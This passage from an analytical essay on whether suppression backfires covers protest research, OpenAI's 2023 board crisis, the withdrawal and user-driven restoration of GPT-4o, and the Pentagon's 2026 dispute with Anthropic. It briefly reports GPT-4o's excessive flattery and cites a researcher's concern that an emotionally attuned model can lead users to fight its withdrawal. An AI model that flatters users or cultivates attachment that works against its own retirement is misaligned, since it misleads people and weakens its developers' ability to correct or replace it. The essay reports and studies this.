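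Suddenness alone doesn't explain the results, since the Instagram block and the Parler shutdown were both sudden, and platforms don't usually give influencers months of notice. A sudden ban interrupts people in the middle of conversations and projects, which gives them a strong reason to look for a way round it that week, but this matters only if there is a good one. An Instagram user with a VPN got back the same photographs and friends, whereas someone who had watched a banned influencer on YouTube had to find them on a smaller site that might have little else to offer.

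Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that removals work best against coincidental attention, as when someone comes across the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones while scrolling through Twitter. Parler's users, by contrast, had chosen a fringe site, and they chose another when it closed. This explanation is a conjecture, since the influencer study couldn't distinguish casual viewers from devoted ones, but it would explain why the same kind of action had such different effects. It would also mean that audience size alone is a poor guide to what a removal will do, because a large casual audience can mostly vanish while a small committed one moves elsewhere together.

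Publicity helped the lesser-known authors, while the most prominent influencers lost the most. The books also benefited because news of a ban spread across the country while the ban covered only a single district or library, so nearly everyone who heard about a book could still borrow it. When a platform removes an influencer, the people who hear about it are mostly the people who lose access.

Nobody varied these features one at a time, and the cases differ in many other ways, including the politics of the people involved and how long researchers followed them. So the features are best treated as questions to ask about a new case. A country that blocks a popular chatbot is in a similar position to China when it blocked Instagram, because habitual users can reach the same product through a VPN, and the block will hold better if they have a good legal substitute. When a company withdraws its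 own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, users have no such route, so those who want it back have to pressure the company.

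## Historical data on protest, repression and votes

Governments have punished their opponents far more harshly than any platform or library could, and some of those opponents went on to win. Political scientists have compared hundreds of uprisings to test whether repression strengthens a movement. The political scientist Omar Wasow has measured how black-led protests in the 1960s changed how Americans voted.

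### A count of uprisings

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Almost all aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory, so the American civil rights movement is not among them.

The researchers searched the literature for nonviolent campaigns and asked experts to identify any they had missed. They took the violent campaigns mainly from existing lists of wars, one of which includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that test, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded.

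Stephan and Chenoweth argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones partly because more people will join a strike or a march than an armed revolt. They also argue, like Gene Sharp, that violence against peaceful people backfires on the government, which may lose foreign support and the loyalty of its own soldiers.

One of their examples is East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975. By 1980 Indonesian forces had destroyed the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the population had died. Indonesia controlled press coverage, and Western governments accepted the annexation. In November 1991 Indonesian troops shot at a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, the capital, and killed more than 200 people. This time a British film-maker filmed the shooting, and broadcasters showed the footage around the world. The US Congress cut off funding for Indonesian military training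 the next year, and in 1999 almost 80 per cent of East Timorese voters chose independence.

The contrast suggests that film of a massacre can matter more than a much larger number of unseen deaths. But the vote came eight years after the shootings, and only after a separate, largely nonviolent struggle had brought down Indonesia's President Suharto, so the massacre alone doesn't explain it.

### Whether repression helped

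Stephan and Chenoweth estimate that, among campaigns that met a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. This shows that nonviolent campaigns withstand repression better, not that repression helps them. Suppose 48 per cent of nonviolent campaigns win whether or not the government attacks them, and 8 per cent of violent campaigns win under attack. Nonviolent campaigns are then six times as likely to win under attack, even though the attacks haven't helped them.

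Testing whether repression backfires requires comparing nonviolent campaigns that faced government violence with those that didn't. Stephan and Chenoweth expected the campaigns that faced violence to do better, but among 94 nonviolent campaigns in the best-known dataset on this subject, government violence had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The test is crude because it records whether a government used violence but not how much or at what stage, and because governments may attack the campaigns they fear most.

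Large-scale disobedience by the security forces predicted success much better. In the same 94 campaigns, such defections multiplied the chances of success by about 46, though with so few cases the exact figure means little. Nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely than violent ones to cause defections, which surprised the researchers.

### Missing failures

Stephan and Chenoweth admit that their data can't include nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed early on. Repression worked best in those cases, so the dataset, like collections of famous censorship blunders, underrepresents successful suppression.

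Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much this matters by rerunning eight statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book on the same data. In the three models that covered all 323 campaigns, nonviolent campaigns clearly did better. The two models that control for the most factors cover only 134 campaigns. The nonviolent advantage was weak in one and indistinguishable from zero in the other. Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result.

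Chenoweth's data probably omit more than one campaign. Dworschak cites a researcher who found 13 overlooked campaigns in South America alone. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that the researcher might have used different inclusion criteria. Dworschak concludes that the evidence that nonviolence works better is inconclusive, not that nonviolence fails.

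Another critic, Alexei Anisin, divided the campaigns into four categories and found that those with some rioting or stone-throwing did better than purely nonviolent ones. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, object that he classed Madagascar's campaign of 1991 to 1993 as riotous even though protesters threw rocks at only 2 per cent of its 147 events. They suggest that size may explain his result, because a large movement is more likely both to win and to include a few rock-throwers. Chenoweth (2023), in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, finds that organised armed violence seems to hurt otherwise peaceful movements, while the effects of unarmed violence are ambiguous.

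Onken and colleagues also point out that a movement's popularity may explain both why it stays peaceful and why it wins. Movements with wide appeal can draw large crowds, so they have less need to take up arms. A complete list of campaigns wouldn't solve this problem.

### Repression that worked

Nonviolent campaigns have recently become less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that as many as 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded, while 8 per cent of violent campaigns did. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. The average campaign in the 1990s drew 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010, and more than half of campaigns now have a violent fringe, up from about a third.

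Governments may also have learned how to respond to protest. Chenoweth describes how they infiltrate movements and provoke members into violence before the movement has broad support, which gives the police an excuse to crack down. Some governments use overwhelming force. Bahrain's government crushed a nonviolent movement in 2011, and Bashar al-Assad's army attacked one in Syria the same year, which led to a civil war. Stephan and Chenoweth noted in 2008 that earlier studies disagreed about whether crackdowns increase protest. Some found that more people protested afterwards, and others found that the effect varied.

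Governments can also act before a mass protest forms. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) describes governments that restrict foreign funding for activist groups, burden them with paperwork, monitor them online and arrest organisers early. Without a mass protest, soldiers don't have to decide whether to fire on a crowd and nobody films a shooting, so the events that turn a government's supporters against it never happen.

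In 2023, Georgia's government proposed a "foreign agents" law aimed at groups with money from abroad. It withdrew the bill after large protests in the capital, but passed a similar law in May 2024 despite renewed protests. The backlash delayed the law by about a year.

Open violence can also be popular. Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency of the Philippines in 2016 after promising to execute drug addicts, and his crackdown killed more than 30,000 suspected criminals. According to Cebul, he remained hugely popular. The killings were public, but many Filipinos evidently didn't consider the victims innocent.

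These cases show that repression can work, but not how often it does, because nobody can count the protests that early arrests prevented or say how many of them would have failed anyway.

### American protests in the 1960s

Civil rights leaders chose to march in Birmingham and Selma, Alabama, partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers. They often protested in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) contrasts these campaigns with the one in Albany, Georgia, where the police chief deliberately held his officers back. In July 1962, some protesters there threw bricks and bottles at the police. *The New York Times* reported the violence on its front page, and Martin Luther King called off further protests and declared a day of penance.

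To see whether this pattern was general, Wasow took a random sample of 500 black-led protests and analysed 3,213 newspaper articles about them. Reporters still tended to use the language of rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, and to write about riots when protesters were violent and the police were not. Violence by either side brought more coverage. The World's *The power of protest* (2020) reports that *The New York Times* gave almost three times as much space to protests where both sides were violent as to those where neither was.

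The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem also rose, from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, during a wave of nonviolent protest. In August 1967, after that summer's riots, about 41 per cent named crime and disorder. Wasow found that the amount of nonviolent protest helped predict later concern about civil rights. He could not show that violent protest predicted concern about disorder, possibly because the two rose and fell almost together.

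He then looked at presidential votes in counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before an election. The Democrats, by then the party of civil rights, gained about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. They lost 2.2 to 5.4 points in mostly white or otherwise comparable counties near protests where protesters were violent.

Counties near riots may have been turning against the Democrats for other reasons, so Wasow also used the weather. After King's assassination on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, about 95 per cent of them within a week. Rain keeps people indoors, and a wet week in April shouldn't otherwise change how anyone votes in November. Rainfall therefore spread the protests across counties almost as a lottery would. Researchers call something that does this an instrument, and the calculation is roughly:

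effect of a protest = difference in vote change ÷ difference in share of counties exposed

Suppose 40 per cent of dry counties but only 20 per cent of rainy ones were near a violent protest, and the Democratic vote fell by 1 point more in the dry counties. The extra 20 per cent of counties account for that whole point, so the estimated effect on each is 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 points.

Wasow estimated a loss of 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90 per cent white. Rain in the days before the assassination had no clear relationship with the vote, and neither did rain later in April, when there were few protests. That makes it less likely that rainy counties voted differently regardless of the protests.

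The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In ordinary comparisons of the same counties, the loss is only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so the data contain far fewer independent comparisons than counties, and any other difference between wet and dry regions that year could distort the result.

The Republican Richard Nixon, who campaigned on law and order, narrowly beat the Democrat Hubert Humphrey in 1968. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the violent protests that followed King's murder in April, assuming they had lost Democrats about 2 points, near the low end of his estimates. Humphrey won about 75 per cent of the simulations. If that is right, the protests helped to elect a candidate whom most of the protesters would have opposed.

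The evidence that police violence helped the marchers is less direct. Wasow links police violence to the amount and tone of news coverage, and nonviolent protest to votes, but he had no county-level news data to connect the two findings. He did not estimate how many votes a police attack shifted.

Other studies have found that riots can bring gains. Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that violent protest in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and increased support for certain education ballot measures. Another researcher found that, in some conditions, black political violence led to higher welfare spending. Wasow accepts that violence may win concessions from officials while increasing public support for repression. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos warns against applying the 1968 results to recent protests, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far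 more destructive.

### Which lessons carry over

The history suggests that repression is more likely to backfire when the audience sees the punishment and thinks it unjust, the target has stayed peaceful, and the punisher's own side is divided. Defections from the punisher's side have the strongest statistical link to a movement's success. Wasow's data support the importance of peaceful conduct and media coverage, while the evidence that visible injustice matters comes mostly from cases such as Dili.

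Division probably carries over best to a company's board. A board that dismisses a chief executive needs staff and investors to accept the decision, much as a government needs soldiers to obey. A regulator is less vulnerable because a company's employees can't cancel a fine by refusing to cooperate, but politicians can still cut its budget or rewrite its powers.

Onlookers also judge a company by its conduct. A company that has broken a clear safety rule resembles the protesters who threw bricks in Albany, because the public has a reason to accept its punishment, while one punished for criticising the government is more like the peaceful marchers. But few fines or licence conditions will cause as much outrage as a massacre, so the size of the reactions in these studies is a poor guide to the backlash regulators should expect.

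Like the protesters, an advocacy group can lose sympathy because of a violent fringe. People who campaign peacefully for AI safety therefore have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to condemn acts like the 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But Wasow studied a period with more than 750 violent protests and cautions that a smaller number might have a different effect or none, so his estimates can't show how much damage a single attack does.

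## OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman and of GPT-4o

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, but strong complaints from users led it to restore the model within days. Six months later it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again and did not bring it back.

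It is not obvious that OpenAI removed either Sam Altman or GPT-4o mainly for safety reasons, or that withdrawing GPT-4o backfired, though both episodes look like safety measures that backfired.

### Five days in November

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including a for-profit arm in which Microsoft held a 49 per cent stake (Crouse, 2023, *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*). The board's six members were Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

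- 16 November: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.
- 17 November: The board announced its decision. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he quit the company.
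- 19 November: The board publicly stood by its decision. It replaced Murati, who was by then trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. During his two days in charge, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.
- 20 November: Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Good Morning America puts the total workforce at about 800.
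- 21 November: The board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.
- 29 November: Altman formally returned. OpenAI named a new board made up of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and Microsoft gained a seat as a non-voting observer.

### What Altman gained and lost

Altman came back to a friendlier board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. In March 2024 the new board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. OpenAI also announced three more directors, a whistleblower hotline and a stronger policy on conflicts of interest, so the affair brought some new checks on the company's leaders.

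Several people who had raised concerns then left. Jan Leike, former co-lead of the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and publicly criticised OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Murati left that September. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that by the end of 2024 the company had decided to dissolve both the Superalignment team and her own, which studied the risks of far more capable AI. She also worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra. But she said the company had been shifting from research to commercial products throughout her time there, so it might have closed the teams anyway.

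Altman's reputation suffered later. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman. At the trial in spring 2026, former colleagues accused Altman under oath of lying. Their testimony inspired many internet jokes (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Altman denied being dishonest and called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Altman kept his job.

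By then OpenAI was worth $852 billion. This is poor evidence of a backfire, because its rivals were also booming, and Anthropic was preparing to go public too. A better test is whether the board achieved its aim. In December 2023 Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the directors had wanted "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023). They wanted a chief executive who would answer to the board, but Altman returned and they lost their seats.

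On that measure the dismissal backfired, though perhaps by less than it seems. McCauley testified that the directors already doubted whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit business. If Altman was withholding information from them, the three board votes they gave up were already of little use.

### Was it about safety?

Fortune (2024) called the directors who fired Altman a "safety-first board". A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the directors fired Altman because trust between him and them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers thought the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct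 "did not mandate removal".

The directors also talk about trust, but they include safety among the things they couldn't trust Altman about. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives an example from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

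Other complaints had little to do with safety. Toner has said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

The testimony in Musk's lawsuit supports both readings. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. But she described her own concerns as "completely management related". RTÉ reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors. He confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner testified that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to its oversight, rather than any single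 cause.

Each of these sources has a stake in the dispute. The new board had already taken Altman's side when it hired WilmerHale, and it published only a summary of the firm's review. Murati now runs a rival AI company. But their accounts can be reconciled. The directors seem to have fired Altman because they couldn't rely on what he told them, including about safety, rather than because a particular product was dangerous or the company was moving too fast.

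Some of those involved also worried about the longer term. In 2023 Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as people). This is a safety concern in a broad sense, but the board's announcement did not mention it. The staff therefore had no safety argument to judge, and their revolt is weak evidence of how they would have reacted if the board had publicly accused Altman of misleading it about safety reviews.

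### Why the board lost

The revolt looks at first like a martyr effect. Employees posted hearts online in support of Altman's return, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". The letter complained about the board's process.

But signing the letter did not always mean sympathy for Altman. Sutskever, whose concerns had led to the dismissal, testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati, who had supplied much of his material on Altman, was the first signatory. Nobody surveyed the staff before and after the dismissal, so it is unknown how many became more loyal to Altman and how many were already loyal.

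Altman and Murati also helped with the letter. On the Sunday night, during an exchange of 78 text messages, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board. By the next morning she was telling Microsoft's chief technology officer that Sutskever had signed "our petition". This resembles the campaign against Iowa's judges, in which leaders organised a resentment that already existed. Two executives could hardly have got 750 people to sign a letter they disagreed with.

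The staff also had a financial reason to sign. Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). These stakes were presumably worth much less in 2023, but employees still had far more to lose from the company's collapse than the independent directors, who held no stake.

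Equity explains why staff wanted the board to back down better than it explains why they threatened to leave, since leaving might have made their shares worthless. It also did not decide everyone's behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who later resigned, gave up his equity so that OpenAI's exit agreement would not bind him (Fortune, 2024).

Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could move together and keep working under Altman. Otherwise they would have had to look for jobs one by one, and few other companies had the computing power they needed. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so the directors could not just hire new people and start again.

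The directors made this easier for their opponents. WilmerHale found that they had rushed the decision without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They also did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. They had Sutskever's 52-page memo but were reluctant to say why they had acted, even when the interim chief executive they had chosen threatened to quit over it.

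The directors had also misjudged Murati. According to Toner, Murati said she would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the decision, but did not seem to understand that she was the person best placed to do so. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out. Murati never told her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the decision.

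The texts from that weekend give conflicting clues about what finally moved the board. Altman complained that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", which suggests they were wavering before the letter arrived. But Murati told him they were convinced of their decision and "don't care if everyone quits". The board gave in after Microsoft made its offer and Sutskever changed sides.

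The staff most likely won because Microsoft's offer gave them the power to do so and the board's secrecy gave them little reason not to use it. Defections also help uprisings succeed, and within three days the board had lost the support of both OpenAI's chief scientist and its choice to succeed Altman. Publishing the evidence might have kept one or both of them on the board's side. It might not have won over the rest of the staff, since lawyers who had read 30,000 documents still did not think Altman's conduct required his removal.

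According to California Insider, Altman said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn and restored

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025 OpenAI undid an update that had made the model excessively flattering. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

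Within hours of GPT-4o's removal, users posted complaints and petitions, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Within days he acknowledged the criticism, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest through 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and sorted the complaints into types. About 27 per cent of the posts described an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, as a friend or a source of comfort. About 13 per cent described depending on it for work or creative projects, and 6 per cent described both.

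Lai then tested whether the loss of choice had turned private disappointment into a political demand. A computer search identified posts that mentioned losing a choice and posts that used the language of rights, such as consent or fair treatment. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

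Posts were most likely to discuss rights when they described the loss of choice in strong terms. Of the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 16 discussed rights. Of the 41 that described the loss more mildly, only 6 did, the same proportion as among posts that barely mentioned choice or didn't mention it. Lai considers this consistent with reactance, but warns that it rests on very few posts.

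People who say that a company forced a change on them are close to saying that they had a right to refuse it, so the two kinds of language would tend to appear together whatever caused the protest. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific users could have written many of the 31. The study describes well what the protesters said, but it can't show that letting people keep GPT-4o from the start would have prevented the protest, or what share of ChatGPT's users minded the change.

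Brehm thought that substitutes would soften reactance, but GPT-4o's users seem to have lacked them. Lai found few posts by people who planned to move to another company's model. Many felt that their companion existed only inside GPT-4o, so they saw protest as the only way to get it back. Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and only about 2 per cent of those that could be classified were mainly about alternatives. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 per cent said that nothing else was as good, and 37 per cent cited trust or a relationship. These percentages are approximate because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts and Wu has so far checked only part of its work.

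### Safety or a simpler product

OpenAI had safety reasons to want people to stop using GPT-4o, including the model's flattery in April 2025. The company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. An employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw users' attachment itself as a danger, because a model that responds very well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

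But OpenAI did not treat GPT-4o like a dangerous product. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, it removed other older models too, so that most people would use GPT-5. It gave GPT-4o back to paying users after a few days, and it left versions available to software developers. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it said that almost everyone had moved to newer models and that retiring old ones would let it focus on those models. It did not mention flattery or dependence. It retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 on the same day.

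The withdrawal therefore seems to have been mainly a simplification of the product, although safety concerns shaped what replaced GPT-4o. The clearest safety restraint came between the two withdrawals. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This also angered people. Wu counted 5,746 posts opposing this kind of interference with how a model behaves, about half as many as the 11,613 demanding access to GPT-4o.

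### The second attempt

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. The company said it had restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to adjust and liked its warmth. It said it had since given newer models more personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Users circulated petitions and posted more than ever, but OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

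The 0.1 per cent figure makes the remaining audience look smaller than it was. It is a share of all users, but only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 had a subscription, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers. It is also 100,000 people for every 100 million users. OpenAI had also switched emotional conversations to other models, which may have driven away some of the people who valued GPT-4o most.

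Among AI cases, the two withdrawals of GPT-4o come closest to a controlled comparison, because the company, the product and much of the audience were the same.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | About two weeks |
| Who lost access | Most users, for whom it had been the default | Paying users who still chose it |
| Replacement | GPT-5, newly launched | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth and tone |
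| Time already spent with alternatives | None | Six months |
| Posts under #keep4o | A sharp peak | The highest peak of the eight months Wu studied |
| Result | Restored to paying users within days | Retirement went ahead |

The two weeks' notice probably does not explain the different result, because it did not make the protest quieter. Posting rose quickly after the announcement, peaked around the retirement itself and then declined slowly. This fits the finding that people resist a new rule most before it takes effect. An announced date may also help a campaign by giving supporters something to organise around.

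The size of the audience better explains why OpenAI held firm. In August 2025 it upset many people at once, including subscribers who might have cancelled. By February 2026 most of them had spent six months with newer models, and those who still chose GPT-4o were probably the most attached to it. They protested hard, but there were too few of them to threaten the business. The 61,846 posts in Wu's dataset came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each.

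The better replacement probably mattered too, as did what OpenAI had learned from the first protest, since it says the complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All these differences favoured the second attempt, so comparing the two attempts can't show how much each difference mattered. A fair test of whether advance notice helps would give two similar groups of users the same replacement on the same day and warn only one group beforehand.

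Later retirements suggest that some complaints are normal even when a company gives notice. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the date in November 2026, users again called the change painful and the replacement worse. The same month, OpenAI gave a month's notice that it would drop ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December. A petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks OpenAI to keep the standard mode alongside the new one.

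The backlash to the first withdrawal of GPT-4o kept the model in ChatGPT for six more months for paying users, but the withdrawal still ended most people's use of it. The intervention therefore partly succeeded, but it also helped to create a movement that has outlasted the model. In October 2026 the campaign was still trending on X, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI was about to stop offering developers the earliest version of GPT-4o, and one supporter had proposed that it publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it.

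If OpenAI ever agreed to release GPT-4o's weights, its attempt to withdraw the model would have truly backfired. A company can't recall weights once people have copied them, so GPT-4o would be harder to restrain than it was before the withdrawal.

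## Government and industry pressure on Anthropic and Alex Bores

In the cases so far, most of the targets were people, books and products that someone thought needed limits. In 2026 the US government and part of the AI industry put pressure on two advocates of limits on AI, Anthropic and Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator, had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. If people rally to anyone they see as a victim of injustice, they should also rally to advocates of AI safety, and attacks on those advocates could help their cause.

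### The contract dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on how the military could use Claude and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling on one of the resulting lawsuits.

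Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal missions reliably on its own, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave him three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

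Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the people running the company "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

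### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon said the dispute was about one principle, the military's ability to use technology for all lawful purposes. It argued that a vendor who restricted lawful uses was inserting itself into the chain of command and putting troops at risk, as Fortune reported in March. According to Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic's Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026), domestic surveillance by the Pentagon is already illegal. Amodei replied that AI lets the government do things that the law does not yet cover.

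Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave more specific reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their restrictions, but only if the military called them for permission at the time.

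Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the episode to media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

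Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That is a reasonable worry about future versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train, but it applies to every AI company. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was in itself no riskier than similar models, which left the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust the company.

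### Claude's rise in the app store

Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February, the day after the two announcements. By Monday it was the most downloaded app across all American phones, according to research firm Sensor Tower's figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Later that week it was the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries.

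Claude was already climbing Apple's App Store ranking before the dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and had been in the top ten ever since. The ranking can't show how much of the growth came before the dispute, because the most popular apps can be far ahead of the rest, and the last few places may have been the hardest to gain.

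The sign-up figures are hard to interpret for the same reason, and they come from Anthropic itself. The company told Semafor that daily sign-ups had tripled since November, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they had quadrupled since the start of the year. Both periods include the advertisements and several new products. If sign-ups had already doubled between New Year and late February, for example, the dispute could account for only the second doubling.

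### Sympathy for Anthropic or anger at OpenAI

Some of Claude's new users were probably leaving ChatGPT, since OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Hegseth's post.

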